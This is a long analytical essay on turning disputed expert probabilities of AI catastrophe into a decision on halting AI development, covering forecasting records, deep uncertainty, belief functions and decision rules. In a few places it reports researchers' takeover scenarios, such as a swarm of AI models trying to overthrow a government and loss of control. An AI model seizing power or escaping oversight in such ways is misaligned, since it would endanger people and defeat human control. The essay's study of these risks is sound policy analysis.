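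On other subjects the experts had no such advantage. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap small enough to be due to chance. An analyst applying Cooke's method could therefore favour either group by choosing test questions about AI or about climate technology.

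The individual forecasters were also no more accurate than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many questions were about quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

Other tests of AI forecasts mostly show the same pattern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that when the researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2023, superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress most. Machine-learning researchers improved in the second year, but the superforecasters did not. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that over the 18 months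 to October 2026, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had argued in 2025 that artificial general intelligence might arrive by 2030, but he reports that his own numbers were also too low.

Experts have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a difficult programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026, experts and superforecasters predicted that by December AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take humans about three and a half hours, up from one and a half. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that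 METR had reported a model at three hours and six minutes before that survey closed.

Forecasts of AI progress have sometimes been about right, sometimes too low and sometimes too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was close on four of five benchmarks and about 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters in 2025 underestimated AI companies' revenue growth but overestimated how prominent AI would become in public opinion. An earlier analysis for Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus users underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated other indicators, such as computing power.

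### Accuracy and p(doom)

The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants in the 2022 tournament into four groups by short-range accuracy and compared their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. But the test used only 38 questions and participants differed little in accuracy, so it could easily have missed a real relationship. For now, these records don't show whether better forecasters are more or less worried.

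A decision-maker can defer to different experts on different parts of the problem. AI experts and trend lines have predicted the pace of AI progress better than superforecasters have. That record provides almost no evidence about how dangerous a given level of progress would be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) separated the two questions by asking for the chance, under different rates of progress, that by 2100 AI causes a disaster killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert estimate was 2% if progress by 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

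If those were the only two possibilities, her overall estimate would pass 3% once she gave rapid progress more than a one-in-eight chance. A government that accepted her two conditional figures could rely on the experts with the best record to estimate the chance of rapid progress. The threshold is a rough guide, because intermediate rates of progress are possible and because a disaster that kills 10% of people is less severe than extinction, which raises the break-even. The sceptics of 2023 might also reject her 10% estimate for rapid progress, since their doubts went beyond the speed of AI progress.

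## Does the disagreement mean that no single probability should be used?

Averaging the experts' estimates and deferring to some of the experts both produce one probability, which a decision-maker can compare with the break-even probability. Some critics think the disagreement shows that nobody knows the probability, so governments should decide without one. Bayesians, who use probability to represent every kind of uncertainty, reply that a government deciding whether to halt AI acts on a probability even if it doesn't state one.

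### Deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can calculate, from uncertainty, which they cannot. Policy analysts later extended uncertainty to cover cases where people offer probabilities but cannot agree on them. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Lempert, Popper and Bankes, proposed that planners ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests across many possible futures, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring.

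According to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, deep uncertainty exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, which probabilities to use, or how to value the outcomes. Any one of these is enough. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel's *Deep Uncertainty* lists disagreement among experts about probabilities as a kind of uncertainty that probability cannot handle.

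The dispute over AI meets all three conditions. Experts disagree about which past events AI resembles, their probability estimates differ by orders of magnitude, and some safety leaders doubt that permanent loss of control would be as bad as extinction.

Meeting the definition does not show that a single probability would be misleading. Two forecasters who cannot agree whether the chance of rain is 30% or 40% also meet it, but either number is good enough for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The stronger case against single numbers is practical. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, warns that methods built on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions when uncertainty is deep. In a slide presentation, Lempert adds that competing analyses can contribute to gridlock. If a government cited the example panel's geometric mean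 of odds, 1.0%, to justify continuing AI development, opponents could cite 12.2% from the same five experts.

### The argument that the estimates have no basis

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the numbers themselves. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they describe three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic: counting similar past events, calculating from a reliable theory, or pointing to a record of good judgement. They think all three fail for AI catastrophe. Their case against track records depends partly on how many forecasts it would take to expose someone who exaggerates rare risks, and far fewer are needed when forecasters answer the same questions.

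Forecasters have tried to base estimates on past events, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps to estimate whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Some researchers have instead used theory, estimating how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must perform about as many calculations as a brain. Even if that assumption held, it would not show whether people could control such an AI.

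Narayanan and Kapoor also read the reasons that participants in the 2022 tournament gave for their forecasts. They found speculation that anyone might offer, and no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster. In one scenario, an AI cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally kills everyone.

This argument weakens low estimates as much as high ones. If nobody has a method for estimating the risk, the superforecasters' 0.38% has no better basis than the safety leaders' 25%. Narayanan and Kapoor mention possible reasons for underestimation but set them aside, because people use high estimates to justify restricting freedom, and Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle is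 about who must justify a policy and doesn't settle how large the risk is. It also applies less to private decisions, and they accept that forecasts may help companies. On their view, a developer could postpone its own training run because its staff put the risk at 10%, but a government could not force a halt for that reason alone.

They repeated the argument in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* and extended it to the rest of the cost-benefit calculation. They argue that nobody can reliably quantify the benefits lost by restricting AI, and that restrictions might even increase the danger. In the break-even formula, this would mean that C and r are as uncertain as p, and that r could be negative. They expect the two camps to keep disagreeing, so they want policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their own assumptions turn out to be wrong.

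Their later essay also calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the risk might really be zero and that research could settle whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the question. Such measurements may not be possible in time for AI. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, expects the answers to come too late.

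Narayanan and Kapoor have not withdrawn the argument as AI has advanced. *At a glance*, a list of their essays that runs to August 2026, still includes the 2024 essay among their foundational work. In May 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute published their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which opposes sweeping restrictions without discussing probability estimates. They argue that a government needs a stronger justification to restrict an activity because of harms that have not yet happened, and a stronger one still if a less restrictive measure would work. They do not rule out precaution.

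Other critics want to focus on the reasoning behind an estimate instead of the number. The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* draws on its writers' work on environmental risks, and they claim no special knowledge of AI. It recommends examining the pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind apparently precise claims. Forecasters can do this and still give a number, as the participants in the 2023 debate did when they looked for the cruxes of their disagreement.

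### Sets of probabilities

A decision-maker who does not trust any one probability can use a set of them and treat each as permissible. For the example panel, the set could run from 0.01% to 50%.

A set of probabilities can show how much someone knows. Suppose one urn holds 50 black balls and 50 white ones, and another holds 100 black and white balls in an unknown mixture. A person using a single probability might give a 50% chance of drawing black from either urn. With sets, she would say 50% for the known urn and 0 to 100% for the unknown one.

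With a break-even probability of 3%, expected losses favour continuing at the low end of the set and halting at the high end. The set therefore does not rank the two options, and the decision-maker needs a further rule to choose between them.

Evidence can move all the panel's estimates to one side of the 3% break-even. If everyone agrees how strongly new evidence counts, raising every estimate above 3% would take a finding about 300 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Lowering every estimate below 3% would take a finding about 32 times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. Reassuring evidence could settle the panel's dispute more easily than alarming evidence, because the highest estimate, 50%, is closer to 3% in odds than the lowest, 0.01%.

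Someone still has to decide where the set of probabilities begins and ends. A set that stops at 50% excludes the nine safety leaders who gave 70% or more in 2026. University lecture notes, also called *Deep Uncertainty*, raise a similar problem with methods that test a plan against many scenarios. The results depend on the range of scenarios, so choosing the range has the same effect as choosing a probability distribution that gives no weight to anything outside it.

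### Belief, Plausibility and ignorance

A set of probabilities shows that the probability is uncertain but not why. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), published in May by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, proposes a way to separate evidence of safety from a lack of evidence. It uses the mathematical theory of evidence that Glenn Shafer set out in a 1976 book.

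Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three. Belief is the weight of evidence for a claim. At least one of the six faces has a star, so your Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, or 17%. Plausibility is the weight left after subtracting the evidence against a claim. Two faces are blank, so at most four could have a star, and the Plausibility of a star is 4/6, or 67%. If you had to give a single probability, you might extrapolate from the faces you have seen and say 1/3.

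Lohn would record an expert's opinion as three numbers that add up to 100%: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. For the star, these are 17%, 33% and 50%. To turn them into a probability, Lohn leaves out ignorance and divides the first number by the sum of the first two.

Experts with very different probabilities could then have the same Belief. Lohn shows this with the 2023 debate, in which the sceptics' median estimate began at 0.1% and the concerned group's began at 25%, which is 250 times the sceptics' figure.

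| | Certainty for | Certainty against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned expert | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

Both have a Belief of 0.05%, so they agree about how much evidence points to catastrophe. They disagree about how much points away from it and how much is missing.

Nobody asked the participants for these figures, and Lohn does not think they describe the real groups. Lohn infers from the historical comparisons each side made that the concerned group had high certainty for catastrophe and the sceptics had high certainty against it.

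The invented sceptic's position is also odd, because he lacks half of the relevant information but still gives a probability of 0.1%. That makes sense only if he expects the missing half to look like the half he has. If he split the missing half evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, his probability would be about 25%. The concerned expert's would be about 50%, so the gap between them would shrink from 250-fold to twofold. Decision-makers could learn a lot by asking a sceptic how he allowed for what he doesn't know.

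Lohn suggests asking experts for a probability as usual, then asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

### Combining a sceptic and a concerned expert

Lohn also describes rules for combining experts' answers. If a sceptic puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, a concerned expert puts it at 25%, and neither admits any ignorance, the sceptic's three numbers are 0.1%, 99.9% and 0, and the concerned expert's are 25%, 75% and 0. The analyst multiplies each of the sceptic's numbers by each of the concerned expert's.

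| Sceptic | Concerned expert | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| For, 0.1% | For, 25% | 0.025% | agree on catastrophe |
| Against, 99.9% | Against, 75% | 74.925% | agree on no catastrophe |
| For, 0.1% | Against, 75% | 0.075% | conflict |
| Against, 99.9% | For, 25% | 24.975% | conflict |

The conflicting weight adds up to 25.05%. Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards it and divides the remaining weights by 74.95%, so the weight on catastrophe becomes 0.025% / 74.95%, or 0.03%. Because the inputs assign no weight to ignorance, the Belief, Plausibility and probability of catastrophe all equal 0.03%.

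The combined figure is lower than either expert's estimate because Dempster's rule is designed for independent evidence. When the experts assign no weight to ignorance, the rule gives the same result as starting at 50% and multiplying the experts' odds. An estimate of 25% then counts as evidence of safety, so adding a second expert at 25% lowers the combined figure to 0.01%.

Yager's rule assigns the conflict to ignorance instead of discarding it. The Belief in catastrophe is then 0.025%, and the Plausibility is 0.025% + 25.05%, or about 25%. This range preserves the disagreement, but it contains the 3% break-even probability. Adding experts widens the range. Applying the rule to the estimates of all five members of the example panel at once would give a Belief of one in 20 billion and a Plausibility of 55%.

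The results also depend on how the analyst interprets the rest of an expert's estimate. An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might mean that the other 75% is evidence of safety, or that she doesn't know. Lohn also considers an analyst who thinks the experts are only 30% reliable, and so multiplies their certainties by 0.3 and counts the remaining 70% as ignorance. The table applies each reading to the same two experts.

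| What the analyst assumes | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.025% | 25% |
| Both experts are 30% reliable | Dempster | 5.4% | 56% |
| Both experts are 30% reliable | Yager | 5.3% | 57% |
| The rest is ignorance | Either | 25% | 100% |

Trusting both experts less raises the Belief in catastrophe from far below the break-even point to above it, because it weakens the sceptic's near-certainty of safety, which had outweighed the concerned expert's evidence. Treating the sceptic's remaining 99.9% as ignorance would imply that they have no evidence of safety, which is hardly what someone means by a 0.1% chance of catastrophe.

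Lohn recommends neither rule when experts interpret the same evidence differently, which is closer to the situation in AI. Logarithmic pooling suits that case better. With no ignorance, it is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of odds and gives 1.8% for this pair, compared with 12.6% for the linear pool.

Lohn acknowledges that no combination rule is always right and that the rules can produce paradoxical results. Suppose one expert gives a 99% chance to AI being safe and a 1% chance to people gradually losing control. Another gives a 99% chance to a sudden takeover and a 1% chance to a gradual loss of control. Dempster's rule gives 100% to gradual loss of control, which both experts thought very unlikely, because it is the only outcome to which both gave any weight.

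Asking for Belief and Plausibility also requires experts to quantify what they cannot measure. Their answers could be less accurate than probabilities, which analysts have more practice with, or more accurate if judging an expert's reliability is easier than judging the claim itself. Lohn offers the method mainly as a better way to think and talk about the risk, and for that purpose the extra questions are more useful than the combination rules. Lohn also warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always the lowest and highest possible probabilities, since conflicting evidence can make that interpretation invalid, so a government cannot simply compare them with its break-even.

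### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian handles uncertainty about a probability by averaging the candidate estimates, weighting each by her confidence in it (a linear pool). If an official is 90% confident that the sceptics' 0.1% is right and 10% confident that the concerned group's 25% is right, her probability of catastrophe is 2.6%, and 2.5 of those 2.6 percentage points come from the high estimate. Great uncertainty about the risk therefore gives little reassurance to someone who takes the high estimates at all seriously.

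The official does not need exact weights, so she can use this method even if critics are right that the 90% and 10% have no better basis than the original estimates. With a break-even of 3%, she needs only to judge whether the concerned group has more than about a 12% chance of being right. Narayanan and Kapoor would call that judgement a guess too, but it is much narrower than estimating the probability of catastrophe from scratch.

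The government must still decide whether to halt AI development, even without a number. Continuing is the best decision only if the probability of catastrophe is below the break-even. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers warned of disaster without data from large statistical trials. It argues that decision-makers have no alternative to rough and contested expert probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options. Climate researchers had a similar dispute over whether to attach probabilities to future scenarios. Those in favour argued that if experts gave none, people who knew less would supply their own.

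A government that avoids numbers can also contradict itself. Suppose it rejects the halt in the 3% example because the risk is too uncertain, then approves a safety programme that costs half as much and would remove a tenth of the risk. The programme's break-even probability is 0.5C / (0.1 × 100C), or 5%. Approving the programme makes sense only if the probability of catastrophe is above 5%, and rejecting the halt makes sense only if it is below 3%, so at least one of the decisions is wrong.

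Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a halt restricts people's freedom and a safety programme does not. A Bayesian would add this restriction to C, which raises the break-even probability for the halt and may remove the contradiction. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can put a figure on the restriction. This disagreement is about C, so it would remain even if every expert gave the same p(doom).

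They also worry that expected-loss calculations become absurd if extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, because even a tiny probability would then justify any policy. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. The absurdity can also be avoided by setting a finite loss, L, as most of the models that derive an acceptable risk do.

Part of the Bayesian case depends on how the government will use the probability. A single probability is enough to choose between two options once the government has settled C, L and r. But it is a poor summary for a public debate, because 2.6% could mean that everyone agrees on 2.6% or that they are split between 0.1% and 25%. Those cases also differ in how much the government might gain by gathering more evidence before an irreversible step.

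### When an estimate is too low to believe

The estimates at the bottom of the range have a problem that does not affect the others nearly as much. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A).

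Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Its readers think there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of the disaster if the argument is flawed. Multiplying these gives one in a million for the second half of the formula, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

A one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is a modest estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also describe the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the bomb's designers had left one reaction out of their model.

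Safety reports for particle accelerators are an extreme example of the problem. One analysis put the chance that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York would destroy the Earth in a given year at below two in a billion. The argument had about 30 steps, so a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance that it was wrong. It did have a gap, because it relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, and people can only observe a planet that has survived. The accelerator had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom published a correction, which happened to lower the bound. For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, a physicist spoke of odds below one in 10⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) observes that such a number is far smaller than the chance that the estimate is wrong.

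The formula changes the example panel's low estimates proportionally far more than its high ones. Suppose a decision-maker gives each expert's argument a 10% chance of being seriously flawed, and would put the risk at 5% if it were. The 0.01% estimate then becomes 0.5%, about 50 times higher, and the 50% estimate becomes 45.5%. The panel's geometric mean of odds rises from 1.0% to 3.2%, while the linear pool falls slightly, from 12.2% to 11.5%. Both averages are now above the 3% break-even. This result depends on the 5% assumption. If the decision-maker put the risk at 1% when an argument fails, the geometric mean of odds would be only 1.7%, below the break-even.

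Ord and colleagues admit that the risk if an argument fails is the hardest part of the formula to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as another reason for distrust, since no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong. A sceptic may also have already allowed for his own mistakes, in which case the correction would count the same doubt twice, so a decision-maker could ask him whether he has.

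Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate rises to about one in ten million.

Sceptics can make a low estimate more credible by giving several arguments that would fail independently. The Large Hadron Collider's safety case was that black holes would decay, that any that didn't would be unable to shed their electric charge, and that if they could shed it, black holes created by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars. For AI, a sceptic might argue that systems far beyond human ability are unlikely this century, and separately that such a system could not kill everyone. If each argument independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, both would be wrong only 1% of the time. But if both relied on the assumption that the world usually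 changes slowly, an error in that assumption could defeat both.

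## Does a wide range of probabilities favour halting or continuing?

The example panel's estimates range from 0.01% to 50%, on both sides of the 3% break-even probability, so a government that keeps the whole range needs a further rule to choose between halting and continuing. Decision theorists have proposed several rules, most of which favour a halt here as long as everyone accepts that halting reduces the risk. Some favour continuing if experts disagree about that too.

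### Judging each option by its worst case

A government that follows the worst-case rule calculates each option's expected loss under the least favourable probability in the set, then picks the option with the smaller loss. The 3% break-even assumes that the halt costs C, that a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad, and that the halt removes a third of the risk. The least favourable probability is 50% for both options, so continuing has an expected loss of 50C and halting has one of 34.3C. The government therefore halts.

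Only the highest estimate affects this choice. If the range ended at 4%, the government would still halt, because the loss would be 3.67C from halting and 4C from continuing. The choice would stay the same if the expert with the lowest estimate changed it to one in a billion, or if a thousand more experts said 0.01%.

The rule's best-known justification, published by the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler in 1989, rests on a list of conditions that a person's choices might meet. Several are familiar from standard expected-utility theory, such as ranking all the options consistently and never preferring one that is worse in every circumstance. The distinctive condition is uncertainty aversion: someone who is indifferent between two gambles should like a random mixture of them at least as much as either one. For example, a person might be offered $100 for guessing the colour of a ball drawn from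 an urn of 100 black and white balls in unknown proportions. Betting on black and betting on white look equally good. Tossing a coin to choose the colour gives exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains, and a person who dislikes unknown odds may prefer that.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone who meets their conditions chooses as if she had a set of probabilities and judged each option by whichever is worst for that option. The theorem does not specify which set to use. An official whose probabilities of catastrophe ran from 0.5% to 2% would satisfy every condition and continue development.

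### Unanimity, regret and a mixture of best and worst

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* pairs the worst-case rule with a stricter test. A choice is "subjectively rational" if its worst expected result is at least as good as the alternative's worst, and "objectively rational" if its expected result is at least as good as the alternative's under every probability in the set. On the panel's range, halting is subjectively but not objectively rational, and continuing is neither.

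Someone who insists on the stricter test needs a fallback when no option passes it. The economist Truman Bewley suggested staying with the status quo unless an alternative is better under every probability. On the panel's range, a government that follows this rule lets development continue if it is under way and keeps a halt if one is in force. Two governments with the same evidence and values could therefore do opposite things because one of them had halted the year before.

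Another approach is to measure each option's regret, meaning how much worse it turns out than the best choice in hindsight, and pick the option whose largest possible regret is smaller. Halting has a regret of about 1C if the risk is really 0.01%, while continuing has a regret of 15.7C if the risk is really 50%, so this approach favours halting.

The worst-case rule can seem too gloomy, since it gives the lowest estimate no influence at all. Siniscalchi, in *Plausible Priors*, discusses a rule associated with the economist Leonid Hurwicz, which takes a weighted mixture of the worst case and the best. If a is the weight on the highest estimate, a government using this rule halts when

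a × 50% + (1 − a) × 0.01% > 3%,

which is true when a is above about 6%. The required weight depends on the break-even.

| Break-even probability | Weight on the 50% estimate above which the government halts |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 3% | 6% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 30% | 60% |

If the government left out the expert at 50%, leaving 10% as the highest estimate, the weight needed to justify halting at a 3% break-even would rise from 6% to 30%. The weight expresses how cautious the government is and need not reflect any belief about which expert is right. A critic can object that the evidence doesn't determine the weight. But at a 3% break-even, a government would continue only if it nearly ignored the 50% estimate.

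### Demanding more confidence when the stakes are higher

All of these rules use a fixed set of probabilities. In *Confidence and decision*, the decision theorist Hill (2013) proposed that the set should depend on the decision. He argued that the larger the stakes, the more confidence a person needs in a probability judgement before using it. She can rely on loosely held judgements in a minor decision but should drop them in a major one, which leaves a wider set of probabilities.

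Climate science provides the kind of statements this method needs, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports its confidence in each estimate. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) uses the IPCC's figures for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC has high confidence that the figure is virtually certain to exceed 1.5°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely below 5°C. A planner making a small decision could rely on both limits. If a decision demanded high confidence, she could not rely on the upper limit and would have to allow for more warming.

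The philosopher Richard Bradley, with Casey Helgeson and Hill, proposed using this method to turn the IPCC's confidence statements into guidance for decisions. Hill writes in *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting* (2019) that the US Defense Intelligence Agency also reports confidence. He links the idea to what John Maynard Keynes called the weight of evidence, meaning how much evidence there is rather than which way it points. Critics often complain that Bayesian theory gives this weight no role in decisions.

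Surveys of AI experts rarely measure confidence in this sense, so the sets in the table below are invented. The last column shows the result of applying the worst-case rule to each set.

| Confidence required | Permissible probabilities | Worst loss if continuing | Worst loss with a halt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% to 2% | 2C | 2.33C | continue |
| Medium | 0.1% to 10% | 10C | 7.67C | halt |
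| High | 0.01% to 50% | 50C | 34.3C | halt |

People often say that a drastic measure such as a halt needs high confidence. On Hill's approach, continuing needs it too when the stakes are high, because the requirement applies to the probability judgements used to justify either choice. In this example, officials have only low confidence that the risk is below 3%, so they cannot use that judgement to justify continuing.

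The worst-case rule determines which option the result favours, though, and Hill's maxim does not require that rule. A government that applied Bewley's rule to the same sets would find continuing better throughout the low-confidence set. It would find neither option better throughout either of the other two, so there it would stay with the status quo. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill 2018) defends Hill's approach for policy areas where uncertainty is severe. The approach separates officials' beliefs from their caution, so two officials with the same beliefs could require different levels of confidence before acting.

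### If a halt might increase the risk

The results so far assume that halting removes a third of the risk. Now suppose that some experts agree, but others think halting would raise the risk by a tenth. The table gives the expected losses at the two ends of the panel's range.

| Option | Catastrophe at 0.01% | Catastrophe at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.01C | 50C |
| Halt, if it removes a third of the risk | 1.01C | 34.3C |
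| Halt, if it adds a tenth to the risk | 1.01C | 56C |

The worst case is now a 50% chance of catastrophe if development continues and a 55% chance if it halts, so a government that follows the worst-case rule continues. An increase of less than a tenth would be enough to reverse the decision. If a single credible expert thought that halting would achieve nothing, the worst loss from a halt would be 51C, compared with 50C from continuing. The decision to halt, which had depended on the most alarmed expert, now depends on the expert with the lowest opinion of halts.

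A government that minimises its greatest regret would reach a different answer and halt. Continuing when a halt would have cut a 50% risk by a third costs 15.7C more than halting, while halting when it would raise that risk by a tenth costs 6C more than continuing. Cautious people can therefore disagree about a halt even when they accept the same experts, range and costs.

A government could also estimate how likely a halt is to help. It might assume that a halt would either reduce the risk of catastrophe by a third or increase it by a tenth. At a 10% probability of catastrophe, it should then halt if it thinks the chance of a reduction is more than 46%. The required chance is 42% at the panel's linear pool of 12.2%, and 28% at a probability of 50%. If the chance of a reduction is below 23%, a halt raises the risk on average, so no estimate of p(doom) could justify it.

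### Routes by which a halt could add risk

The most common worry is that a careful developer would stop and less careful ones would not. Suppose a careful developer and its rivals are equally likely to build the first dangerous system, and the chance of catastrophe is 9% if the careful developer builds it and 11% if a rival does, so the total risk is 10%. If the careful developer halts alone, a rival will build the system first, and the risk rises by a tenth to 11%. If the halt persuades the rivals to slow down too, the risk might fall by a third to 6.7%. Whether halting lowers the expected risk then depends on how likely the rivals are to follow. The two outcomes balance when that chance is 23%, as in the previous calculation.

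The blogger Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that if the leading AI companies paused, the trailing companies would catch up and all of them would take greater risks. Companies reduce risk through expensive measures, such as monitoring models during training or delaying when something looks dangerous. In his view, they can afford these only if they have a lead over their competitors and some market power. Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating jobs with AI, sponsored the post, and Decker says his views are independent of it.

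Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has made a related case against a campaign strategy he calls "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to thezvi, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander wants a global pause and thinks people should work for one, but he expects that it probably won't happen and that a large share of the futures that go well are ones without it. In those futures, he argues, survival depends on AI companies whose leaders and staff take the danger seriously, so urging those people to stop or resign makes a pause more likely but reduces the chance of surviving without one. thezvi replies that someone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to carry on, and that resignations with public warnings do work.

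These arguments rest on incentives, and there is little direct evidence either way because no leading developer has stopped alone for long. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on how a company can influence its competitors. Amodei says he tells recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. According to thezvi, Amodei admits that a company can have this effect from second place. If so, a careful developer that lost its lead through a short halt would keep some of its influence, though one that stopped for years might lose it all.

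A halt in one country could also give another the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that a decision not to build AI may simply put it in the hands of authoritarian powers, although he also calls for slower progress. The danger depends on the size of the lead. Alexander, as paraphrased in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, estimated that America has about ten times China's computing power and that safety rules cost 1% to 2% of training costs. He also argued that China's strategy is to follow quickly and concentrate on applications, and that chip export controls affect the lead far more than safety rules do.

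Those figures are about regulation. A 2% increase in training costs would barely slow a company down, far less than a halt would. If China's computing power tripled every year while America's stood still, a tenfold American lead would last about two years. A halt of a few months would use up only part of that lead, but an open-ended halt could use up all of it unless China stopped too.

A worldwide halt would remove both of these routes if governments could enforce it, but capabilities could still jump suddenly when training resumed, a problem often called an overhang. Chips and algorithms might keep improving while nobody trained larger models, so the first systems after the halt could be much more capable than the last ones before it, with less time to study anything in between. Some opponents of a pause, such as wolajacy (2026) in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll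 ever have*, instead expect investment in AI to collapse during a pause and to be hard to restart, which would mean fewer new chips and a smaller jump. A critic of halts can put some probability on each outcome, but cannot expect both from the same halt.

Timing also affects the result. Decker sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years, so he thinks a halt now would mostly use up time. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks an out-of-control swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027 and might succeed. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and considers it exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. He thinks AI development should probably slow down now, until developers and governments have the security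 and risk management to slow it later, when it matters most. He does not think an outright shutdown would be simple.

Christiano's position implies that the pace of development changes the risk, which supports the view that at least some slowdowns would help. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also supports significant effort towards restraint, but argues that trade-offs can count against the available forms of restraint even when a significant risk of misaligned AI remains.

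### Who has to make the case

Under Bewley's rule, the panel's range means keeping whichever option counts as the status quo. The public dispute about AI is similar, because people disagree about which side has to prove its case. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who want restrictions, on the principle that a state should not limit freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they connect this principle to the public's right to an explanation. Officials who act on a forecaster's probability must be able to explain it, and they can do that only if the forecaster has explained it to them. An explanation is most needed when a policy is expensive and its costs fall unevenly. Their example is a restriction on releasing open models, which would require the people and companies that benefit from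 them to make a sacrifice because of a speculative future risk.

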